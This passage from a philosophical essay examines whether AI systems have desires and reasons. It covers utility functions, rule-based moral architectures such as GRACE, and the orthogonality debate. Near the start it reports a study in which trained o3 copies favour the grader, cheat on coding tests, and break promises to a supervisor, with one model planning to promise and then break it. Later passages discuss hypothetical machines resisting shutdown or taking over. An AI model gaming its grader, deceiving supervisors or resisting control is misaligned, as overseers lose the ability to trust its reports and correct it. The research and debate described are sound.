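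Their solution was to change what the model believed. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They then trained these copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, written as though certain things were true. One copy might learn that the grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another, and a second copy would learn the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was the difference between the two copies:

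gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (how often it uses that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

Setting the grader's preferences against another party's matters because a model that had learned only that the grader liked a style might have inferred that users liked it too, and used it for that reason.

Across 14 coding tests, the later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law, the gap changed much less. So the models hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general.

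The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports figures from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
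|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of three models had learned to please users, which the grader and which the leadership, though on other tasks the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. This model favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

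This is good evidence that training can make a model try to satisfy its grader. It comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the researchers can't be sure that the documents changed only the beliefs they were meant to change. It also doesn't mean that every trained model will seek reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several similar motivations that are about as plausible. But *Physics of RL* gives a reason to expect reward-seeking when training is varied. In its toy model, patterns of reasoning that go with high reward become more common, and more varied training favours reward-seeking because satisfying the grader leads to high reward in nearly all tasks, while a liking for yellow bulbs does so in only a few.

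The experiment also bears on whether the model has a desire. On the more demanding dispositional theory, someone who wants a thing does whatever she believes will bring it about, so her actions should change when those beliefs change. Højmark and colleagues tested something very close to this, and by that standard the late model plausibly wanted to satisfy its grader. It may have wanted this only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, because their definition covers wanting something as a means as well as for its own sake. The result doesn't show that the model felt anything.

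It is less clear what Scanlon should say. In one transcript, the late model wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, and that the model's tests would fail if it kept its word. Its reasoning ended with a plan to make the promise and break it. In a person, we would call this weighing reasons. But the researchers chose the transcript because it was striking, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what leads it to act.

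### Do language models want anything?

Butlin's account implies that a language model trained only to predict the next word has no goals, because its outputs during training don't affect what it reads next. But a model trained by reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, where each step affects what it sees next, seems to meet Butlin's condition.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire allow language agents, programs built around a language model, to have both. Some of these agents keep text files that record in English what they have observed and what they want. On one theory, an agent desires something if it has an inner sentence about it that plays the right part in causing behaviour, and these agents' files literally contain such sentences. Theories that define desire by the detailed workings of the human mind give less support to the claim that language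 agents have desires.

Others are more sceptical. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intention that would give their words literal meaning. If so, a text file containing "I want coffee" doesn't by itself record a desire for coffee. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them.

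In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the outcomes that seven language models choose also motivate them. The researchers first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or saving lives in different countries. The choices were consistent enough for a single ranking to predict about 94 per cent of further choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition.

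Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work the models wrote for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is about chance. If the models had wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, they should have written better to get them. They were able to write better, since urging them to try hard improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

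Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a model has any incentive to bring about what it chooses. This is a serious problem for inferring desires from a ranking alone. But a model that wanted an outcome would work harder for it only if it believed the offer, and these models may not have believed that a sponsor would fund anything. They did write worse when the prize was harmful, so they weren't ignoring the offers, but safety training could have caused this without any belief about the sponsor. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because they expected models not to believe such statements. A better test would use their method to make a model believe that good work leads to an outcome it ranks highly, then check whether its work improves.

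## What does a utility function leave out of an agent's reasons?

Ronnie's utility function gave the party 10, a film 4 and staying at home 0. These numbers describe what he would choose but not why. Another man might have the same numbers because he hopes to meet a future employer at the party. If the organisers cancel the dancing, Ronnie will probably see the film and the other man will still go to the party. The two men's numbers would differ if we added a party without dancing to the options, but we would have to know their reasons, or watch them choose again, to assign those numbers.

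In decision theory, a preference is only a ranking of two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that people interpret this ranking as a disposition to choose, as a liking, or as a considered judgement that one option is better. The ranking does not include the person's reasons on any of these interpretations.

We also cannot easily infer people's reasons from what they do. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits this behaviour values apples more than oranges. Another assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. It fits just as well, but we cannot use it to predict what the shopper will buy tomorrow.

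### Preferences that come from properties

Rational choice theory usually takes people's preferences as given. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a model of how people form them. Each option has some properties and lacks others, and a person forming a preference focuses on only some of these properties. Dietrich and List call them motivationally salient, and they call the set of them the person's motivational state, M. The person also has a weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks sets of properties against each other. The two together determine what she prefers:

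she likes x at least as much as y in state M if and only if (the properties in M that x has) ≥ (the properties in M that y has)

The salient properties of the two options are her motivating reasons for the preference.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. A woman's weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. Suppose she must choose between a chocolate cake, which is sweet but unhealthy, and an oat cake, which is healthy but not sweet.

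| What she focuses on | Salient properties of the chocolate cake | Salient properties of the oat cake | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Sweet | None | Chocolate |
| Sweetness and health | Sweet | Healthy | Oat |
| Health | None | Healthy | Oat |
| Neither | None | None | Indifferent |

A woman choosing between a chocolate cake and an oat cake at first thinks only about sweetness and wants the chocolate cake. When she starts to think about her health as well, the oat cake's healthiness becomes a motivating property, and her preference reverses. Neither the cakes nor the way she would weigh sweetness against health has changed.

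Dietrich and List show that preferences of this kind follow from two axioms:

1. If two options have the same salient properties, the person is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties become salient but neither option has any of them, her preference between the two options stays the same.

Their theorem also assumes that if she could be in either of two motivational states, she could also focus on just the properties that those states have in common. Given this assumption, her preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation accounts for them in every state. So when the axioms hold, we can explain changes in her preferences by changes in what she focuses on, without supposing that she has started to weigh things differently.

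A stronger version of the second axiom would also keep her preference the same when both options have the newly salient property. Dietrich and List don't require this, because one reason can affect the force of another. For example, a man is choosing between two cups of lemon tea, one with milk. He prefers the cup with milk while he thinks only about milk, but he prefers the other once he notices the lemon, because lemon curdles milk. The stronger axiom would forbid this change, since both cups contain lemon.

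One objection to the model is that it can explain any choice, since we can always say that some new property became salient. Dietrich and List reply that it makes testable predictions once we add a hypothesis about salience. For instance, if a person can focus on at most three properties at once, her preferences can rank options into at most 2³ = 8 levels. This answers the objection, but most of the model's predictions then come from psychological hypotheses that it doesn't supply.

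The model is compatible with both sides of the dispute about desires. Dietrich and List leave open whether salience is a matter of attention, understanding, emotion or mere awareness. Scanlon could say that a salient property is one that seems to the person to be a reason, and a defender of the Humean theory of motivation could say that it is one the person wants an option to have. The weighing relation can likewise consist of dispositions to prefer some things to others, or of judgements about what is better.

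Dietrich and List's model in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013) is mainly about motivating reasons, but they suggest it can also help us think about how preferences ought to respond to normative reasons. We can ask whether a person focuses on the properties that matter and whether she weighs them properly. An honest finance minister and a corrupt one may both prefer taxing sugary drinks to leaving them untaxed. They could have the same utility function for tax policies, even though only the honest minister focuses on child obesity.

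### One reward for reasons of several kinds

A reinforcement learner usually gets only one reward after each action. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask which normative concepts apply to the parts of such a machine. They distinguish four main groups:

- Deontic concepts, such as right, wrong and required.
- Evaluative concepts, such as good, bad and better.
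- Concepts of fittingness, which concern whether someone responds appropriately to a situation.
- Concepts of reasons, such as counting for or against an action.

An action can be right without being fitting. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes may do the right thing, but the donation isn't a fitting response to the fact that people are dying.

To see how the concepts apply, Knoks and Slavkovik treat the reward function as if it defined the machine's own interests. They reach these results, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation:

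| Part of the learner | Deontic | Evaluative | Fittingness | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a situation, considered locally | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An action in a situation, considered globally | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward signal | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The lamp-keeper shows the difference between the first two rows. Fetching a bulb earns it no points, so locally the action is neither good nor bad. But it is part of the policy that earns the most points, so globally the action is good, and by that standard the lamp-keeper ought to do it.

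Only the reward signal comes close to being a reason, because a positive reward can count as a reason for an action and a negative one as a reason against it. Knoks and Slavkovik think the fit is still poor. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but the machine receives only one reward. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and seem to be more than amounts to add up. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant now and bad for one's health. If a designer counted the pleasure as, say, +3 and the harm as −5, the reward would be −2, which a harmless but slightly boring activity might also get.

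Knoks and Slavkovik concede that having only one reward is less of a problem when an action can have several outcomes with different rewards, or when we treat rewards as reasons for whole policies. But their point about kinds of reasons still matters, because a reason can be important even when another outweighs it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and, on the way, you see a child drowning. You ought to save the child, but the promise helps explain why you feel you should apologise to your friend. A high score for saving the child wouldn't record the promise.

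Some designers, such as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, give the learner a separate reward function for each value and rank the values in a strict order. The learner satisfies the first value as far as it can, then the second, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik consider this an improvement because different rewards can stand for different kinds of reasons, but they object that the order is the same in every situation. A child's life matters more than a promise to come to dinner, but a serious promise might matter more than a small benefit to a child.

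Other designs make it harder to separate the reasons. Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although eating them can earn points. They inferred a reward function from examples of the behaviour they wanted. This function combines the aim of playing well with the restriction on eating ghosts, so Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled way to say what morality requires of the program.

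### Which preferences are acceptable?

Expected utility theory sets out how people should pursue what they prefer and requires their preferences to be consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. For example, it gives no guidance on how to value human and animal lives, or on when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. Lucille, who wants to be an axe-murderer, could meet all of the theory's requirements.

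Many decision theorists would agree and add that their theory was never meant to answer such questions. Dietrich and List distinguish formal rationality, which is about consistency, from substantive rationality, which is also about what people prefer. They note that economists tend to use "rational" in the first sense and philosophers often in the second. Hume accepted only the formal kind, and wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

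So the criticism doesn't refute expected utility theory as an account of consistency. If there are reasons for our ultimate preferences, the theory omits them, and Parfit and his opponents disagree about whether there are any. But the criticism does count against the view that an AI system will have acceptable goals as long as it pursues them consistently.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. Someone choosing between jobs might first judge each job separately by its pay, its usefulness and how interesting it is. She then tries to combine these judgements into a ranking, in a way that depends on the context and may leave some jobs unranked. Finally, she decides. Dietrich and List's weighing relation corresponds to the second stage. They focus on complete rankings, but their approach also allows for incomplete ones.

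### A robot with a list of reasons

An alternative is to keep a machine's reasons separate from its rewards. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that does this with a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. In this logic, a default rule links a fact to a kind of action that the fact supports, but a conflicting rule with higher priority can defeat it.

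In their example, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. If someone is standing on the bridge, the robot will push that person into the water by crossing. Other people may already be in the water, where they will drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot has learned two rules:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

Suppose one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, blocking the robot's way. The robot doesn't yet have a priority between its rules, so it proceeds as follows:

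1. It notes that both facts hold, so both rules apply.
2. It works out that no single move would count both as waiting and as starting a rescue.
3. It looks for sets of rules that it can follow together. It finds two, one containing only the rule about waiting and one containing only the rule about rescuing.
4. It picks one of these sets at random. Suppose it picks the rule about waiting.
5. A filter, which Baum and colleagues call a shield, blocks the move towards the drowning person. The robot chooses among its remaining moves in the way its training on rewards has taught it, and stays where it is.
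6. A "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, tells the robot that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning.
7. The robot gives the rule about rescuing priority over the rule about waiting.

The next time this happens, the rule about rescuing defeats the rule about waiting, and the robot sets off to help. The rule about waiting stays on the robot's list and still applies whenever it doesn't conflict with a rescue. An observer can therefore see that the robot had some reason to wait, which a single reward wouldn't show.

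But the design shares a weakness with rewards in a strict order. Rescuing has priority over waiting whether one person is on the bridge or five, and however likely the rescue is to fail. The robot must also be able to identify which morally relevant facts hold and which moves would begin a rescue. Baum and colleagues assume that it already has the information about moves, and they leave learning it to future work.

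### From the bridge to a therapy assistant

Baum and colleagues had not yet tested their design. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first version and tried it in simulated bridge worlds. A shield stops the robot from pushing people off the bridge, while a neural network learns how to carry out rescues. The robot learned reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred from them. Dargasz also compared it with a learner that had separate moral and practical rewards, and considered the results promising, though the experiments also revealed limitations. Among other problems, Dargasz notes that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A program with fixed rules acted as the judge, so the experiments show that a robot can learn a list of reasons from consistent feedback. They do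 not show that people would give such feedback.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) describe a more general version, called GRACE, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. It has three parts. A moral module uses a list of reasons to work out which kinds of action are permissible, a decision-making module chooses the most useful permissible action, and a guard blocks any action that isn't permissible. A moral adviser outside the system corrects the list.

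Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-priority rule to follow patients' wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the assistant doesn't pass it on or take any other action. The adviser says it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The assistant adds a third rule, to report foreseeable harm, and gives it priority over the privacy rule.

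The patient then sends a similar message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about reporting harm conflicts with the rule about wishes, and the assistant has no priority between them. The moral module therefore permits either action and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. That module may consider how likely the patient is to harm himself, but also how each action would serve the assistant's other goals. This is worrying because the design was meant to keep moral questions separate from the pursuit of goals. The adviser could add the missing priority, but only after someone noticed it was missing.

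In January 2026 Dargasz released two programs, *rbama* for reinforcement learners and *guardiance* for language models. Jahn and colleagues, whose GRACE paper was published in July 2026, describe the programs as proofs of concept. They are developing a full implementation and plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces the system's performance, how reliably the system follows the guidance, and how well it can learn from real human overseers.

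Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) doubt that rules are the right remedy. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, they criticise both rule-based and reward-based methods and argue for focusing on virtue instead. They think that rules and shields often fail in unfamiliar situations and don't give a machine lasting good habits. The therapy assistant shows the first problem, because one extra sentence from the patient can create a conflict that its rules don't settle.

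### Putting the reasons into the numbers

Defenders of utilities can reply that, with a suitable utility function, the robot would make the same choices as it does with its rules. For example, it could gain 1 point for delivering without delay, lose 10 if it doesn't wait when someone is on the bridge, and lose 100 if it doesn't rescue someone who is drowning.

| Situation | Deliver at once | Wait | Rescue |
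|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in danger | 1 | 0 | Not possible |
| Someone on the bridge | 1 − 10 = −9 | 0 | Not possible |
| Someone drowning | 1 − 100 = −99 | −100 | 0 |
| Both | 1 − 10 − 100 = −109 | −100 | −10 |

In each row, the action that the rules require has the highest score. If five people on the bridge should count no more than one, as in the rules, we subtract the 10 points only once. The same method works for the cakes. We can give 3 points to sweet and healthy together, 2 to healthy, 1 to sweet and 0 to neither, counting only the properties that the woman is focusing on. A cake's utility then depends on both the cake and her state of mind, and the numbers reproduce every preference in the earlier table. More generally, whenever someone's reasons lead to a complete and consistent ranking of a finite number of options, we can assign numbers in the same order.

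A utility function needs a complete ranking, and an agent's ranking is sometimes incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she would risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, an extra £100 in one country would decide her choice, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function has to give one country a higher number or give both the same number, so it can't represent her attitude. We could use several numbers for each country, one for each value, and leave some combinations unranked.

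Rewards that a machine receives step by step and adds up can also leave out reasons that depend on past events. For example, whether a robot should phone someone at noon may depend on whether it promised to at nine. A reward for the noon call can reflect this only if the robot's information about its situation at noon includes the promise.

Dietrich and List consider another way to keep utilities fixed, which is to treat every change in preference as a response to new information. A man who stops choosing rich food after having gallstones may simply have learned that it is likely to hurt him. But people's preferences can also change when they learn nothing new. Richard Titmuss's research on blood donation suggested that paid donors may lose sight of the good they are doing. A donor who now thinks only about the money may still know everything he knew before. We could represent his choices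 by counting "giving blood while thinking about money" as a separate outcome. But the utilities would show only that his preference had changed, and we would need the description of the outcome to understand why.

A utility function preserves a person's choices but can lose the reasons behind them. Dietrich and List mention an election in which the candidates who are at least 50 years old are also the ones with at least 25 years of political experience. One voter might care only about age and another only about experience, and the same utility function would describe both voters' rankings. If a 60-year-old political newcomer joined the race, the two would disagree about that candidate. A utility function that also covered possible candidates would distinguish the two voters.

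A designer can also preserve reasons by labelling the parts of a sum. Our score for the robot subtracts 100 points if it fails to rescue someone. If the designer writes "because a person would die" beside the 100, anyone can see what the points are for and dispute them. If the designer instead writes "because drownings are bad for business", the robot will behave the same way as long as every drowning is bad for business. The label matters to someone who wants to correct the robot or predict what it will do elsewhere, but it isn't part of the utility function.

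Neither a utility function nor a list of reasons settles whether reasons come from desires. An objectivist can choose utilities that reflect how strong people's reasons are, and a desire-based theorist can choose utilities that reflect how strongly people want things. Lewis's result restricts how desires can match beliefs about goodness, but we can still rank outcomes by how good they are. We can encode reasons as utilities, but that is no evidence that reasons consist of them, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, we can describe almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, as maximising some utility function. Similarly, a list of reasons might include a rule to rescue drowning people because their lives matter whatever anyone wants, or because the designers want them to live.

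### Who supplies the list?

In GRACE, the moral adviser has the final say. Jahn and colleagues suggest the adviser could be a user, a committee of experts or a set of principles the public has agreed on. If the adviser told the delivery robot that its package mattered more than a drowning person, the robot would add that priority to its list just as it would any other.

Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if it is supported by the reasons the agent has, and externally justified if it is supported by the reasons there actually are. At best, their design can ensure that the robot's actions are internally justified. Whether they are also externally justified depends on whether the judge has taught the robot good reasons.

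Even their own example is open to dispute. The robot learns to rescue a drowning person although it has to push someone else into the water to reach them. Dargasz thinks this is arguably sound reasoning, but many people would at least want to know whether the robot could then save the second person. The explicit rule makes it easier to see what someone might object to, but it doesn't settle whether the objection is right.

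Reward functions need a standard of correctness too. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, Cake or Death, a machine doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. The best policy is to ask which is ethical and then do it. If the reward function defined what was moral, killing the three people would be right whenever the machine was told that killing was ethical. Hardly anyone would accept this, so we must be judging the reward function by some other standard.

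Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. This is a reasonable way to decide what to build when people disagree. But an objectivist will say that people can agree on bad standards, and a desire-based theorist will ask whose desires the negotiation leaves out.

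Knoks and Slavkovik separate two questions about a robot's reasons. The first is why the robot ought to attempt a rescue, and we can answer that someone is drowning. The second is why that fact is a reason to attempt a rescue, and to answer it we need a further theory. A utilitarian might mention the bad consequences of a death and a Kantian the respect we owe to other people, while Schroeder would mention something that the agent wants. The robot's list of reasons answers only the first question, and it would be the same whichever of these theories was true.

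## Would a highly intelligent machine act on reasons that its goals do not supply?

A robot that takes its list of reasons from an adviser will accept bad reasons as readily as good ones. A far more intelligent machine might be able to work out for itself what it has reason to do, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks we can't count on this.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, might therefore have the sole final goal of counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. A machine with the paperclip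 goal would have no wish to spare us if it could turn our bodies into paperclips.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. For example, a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also excludes goals that are too complicated for the agent to use. He argues that anyone who still rejects the thesis must think that, for some goal, no training could produce a highly capable machine that pursued it, and that a rich human society determined to achieve it would fail. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe, and human societies have pursued terrible goals with great skill.

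The orthogonality thesis is only about which machines are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from this claim to the much stronger one that a hostile machine is likely.

### Does the thesis depend on Hume?

The Humean theory of motivation would help Bostrom. If beliefs alone never move anyone to act, then a machine could learn everything there is to know about right and wrong without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom says he doesn't need the theory, because the thesis could be true without it in any of three ways:

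- Beliefs might move the machine, but it might have other desires that are always stronger.
- The machine might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs that would move it.
- The machine might be so unlike us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, and still pursue whatever goal its designers gave it.

John Danaher criticises these suggestions in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He thinks that if moral beliefs move us at all, they must move us strongly, because they give us decisive reasons. But a strong reason can motivate someone only weakly, as when a smoker knows she has very good reasons to quit but keeps smoking. Danaher's objection to the third suggestion, that it does little more than restate the thesis, is stronger.

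The Humean theory also gives Bostrom less support than it seems to. Michael Smith pointed out that, even if the theory is true, a principle of reason might require anyone with certain beliefs to form a desire to help. A machine that followed such a principle would acquire a new desire because of what it believed. Bostrom therefore has to claim, as he does, that a machine could be superb at choosing means to its ends without following such principles. Danaher finds this claim the most suspicious.

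### Is intelligence only skill at planning?

Bostrom discusses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom doesn't deny that the man is irrational, but says he could still be very intelligent, because he may be excellent at prediction and planning. Danaher calls this a "dubious definitional game". He thinks that if Parfit's example works, it works because anyone with great skill at prediction and planning couldn't remain indifferent to his own future pain.

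Parfit's description of the man makes this doubtful. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, and that he will be the one in pain. He has made no mistake that better planning would correct. In a comment on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay by Bentham's Bulldog (2023), the philosopher Richard Chappell distinguishes procedural rationality, which includes weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to reasons. Chappell thinks the man could have the first without the second. So an objectivist like Parfit can accept the orthogonality thesis and add that some very intelligent machines would be badly irrational.

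Danaher is right, though, that Bostrom can't settle the matter with a definition. Even if planning and sensitivity to reasons are different abilities, perhaps no machine could in practice acquire one without the other. Bostrom defends his definition by saying that skill at planning is what we need to know about to predict what a machine will do. A machine that fails every test of rationality in the richer sense may still be very powerful.

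### Three questions about the machine

People often run together three questions about a superintelligence:

1. Does it have any reasons that don't depend on its goals?
2. If so, would it know about them?
3. If it knew about them, would they move it to act?

Objectivists, including primitivists like Scanlon and Parfit, hold that an agent can have reasons that its goals do not supply, and defenders of the desire-based theory deny this. Suppose a paperclip-making machine could spare us, but doing so would serve none of its goals. If it makes no mistakes about its reasons, whether it spares us depends on how judgements about reasons affect an agent's motivation.

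| When does judging that one has a reason move one to act? | If objectivism is true | If a desire-based theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always | The machine has a reason to spare us and feels some pull towards doing so, but its desire for paperclips may be stronger | The machine has no reason to spare us, so it never judges that it has one |
| Only if one is rational in the richer sense | The machine has a reason to spare us, but acts on it only if it is rational in that sense | The same |
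| Only if one already wants to do what one has reason to do | The machine has a reason to spare us, and may know this and not care | The same |

The answer to the third question therefore matters to our safety mainly if objectivism is true. On a desire-based theory, a judgement about reasons could lead the machine to spare us only if the machine made a mistake. It could still have a reason to spare us if we were useful to it. And if Mark Schroeder was right in his early hope that almost any desire gives an agent moral reasons, even a desire for paperclips might do so. But the machine's own goals would supply these reasons.

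### Could it reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that a superintelligent machine might escape our control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They deny that the two claims together show such a machine would threaten humanity, because they think each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The first claim is about general intelligence, like ours but greater, which includes the ability to think about one's goals. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals one already has.

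Müller and Cannon imagine a program whose goal is to win at Go. To become dangerous, it has to think about more than the board. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a program that could have these thoughts couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. A person playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

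Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider such thoughts without accepting them. Suppose the paperclip maker wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its present goal. Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because that would lead to more paperclips.

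The chess example fits Häggström's account better than Müller and Cannon's. The adult stops trying to win because she cares more about the child, so she has revised a lesser goal to suit a more important one. To threaten the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon need an agent who gives up a final goal because it isn't worth pursuing, rather than because it conflicts with another goal.

Some people seem to change even their deepest aims. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is hard to accept, since people who starve themselves for a cause seem to care about it for its own sake. Dung also says that machines may differ from us, because training may fix their final goals independently of their ability to reason. This second reply is better, but it makes the thesis depend on how people build the machines.

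He mainly objects that Müller and Cannon confuse the ability to reason about ethics with the motive to act on that reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to follow their advice.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

Even if moral understanding and moral motivation are different, a machine might tend to acquire them together. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to what matters ethically may have a common source. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove the ethical sensitivity without damaging the machine's general intelligence. He mentions that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves.

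Railton also reports informal polls of his students on cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one case, you can wave the five off the track, but another man will see you, step onto the track and die. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the students said you should wave. In another case, you can save the five only by beckoning a man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Here 60 to 70 per cent said you shouldn't. Most students would trust a roommate less for having beckoned, but not for having waved. Railton thinks that when we judge what to do, we ask what kind of person would do it, and answer with the same models of other people that we use to predict their behaviour.

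If he is right, a machine that learned to predict people well would learn a lot about ethics. But a con artist also needs to know whom people trust and why. The evidence about psychopaths doesn't show that a machine with this knowledge would act ethically, because a machine could be indifferent to people without having poor attention or weak impulse control. Railton recognises that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but he replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one, which requires trust. But copies of a single machine might trust one another completely and still exploit us.

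*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes the more limited claim that the argument for amoral machines is strong for their final goals but weak for how they pursue them. A machine that needed our help might well keep its promises to us. But Armstrong points out that if it cooperated only as a means to its goal, it would stop once cooperation no longer served that goal.

Railton says only that ethical sensitivity could be a deep feature of intelligent machines. Dung notes that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since an intelligent machine without such sensitivity would still be possible. But if intelligent machines usually developed it by default, that would matter a great deal in practice.

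### From moral truth to moral motivation

Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined an argument that would make a superintelligence moral of necessity. In outline:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
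4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

The third premise is judgement internalism, and philosophers who reject it are called externalists. It differs from Bernard Williams's claim that all reasons are internal, because it concerns what follows from making a moral judgement rather than what it takes to have a reason. Häggström later called the premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that they are all true, but admits that his account of why the paperclip maker would keep its goal fails if they are, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals of any kind.

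Many experts accept at least one of the premises. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), for the views of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. Of these specialists, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. On motivation, 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80 per cent towards externalism. Among all 1,429 philosophers who answered the question about motivation, 41.01 per cent favoured internalism and 39.33 per cent externalism, according to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*.

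We can't tell from these figures how many specialists accept both views. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be as low as 6.53 per cent (65.35 + 41.18 − 100). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the overlap is probably smaller than the separate figures suggest.

The second premise is doubtful even if moral realism is true. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a machine clever enough to take over the world would know calculus and that there can't be married bachelors, so it should be able to work out moral truths too. Chappell answers that false moral views can be coherent, even if false views about what is possible turn out not to be. He compares sets of beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each perfectly coherent. Reasoning takes us towards the nearest centre, but nothing marks out the true one. A machine that started with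 strange enough beliefs about value might therefore reason flawlessly and never reach the truth.

Dung focuses on the third premise. He first points out that many internalists accept only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Many internalists also allow that other motives can defeat moral motivation.

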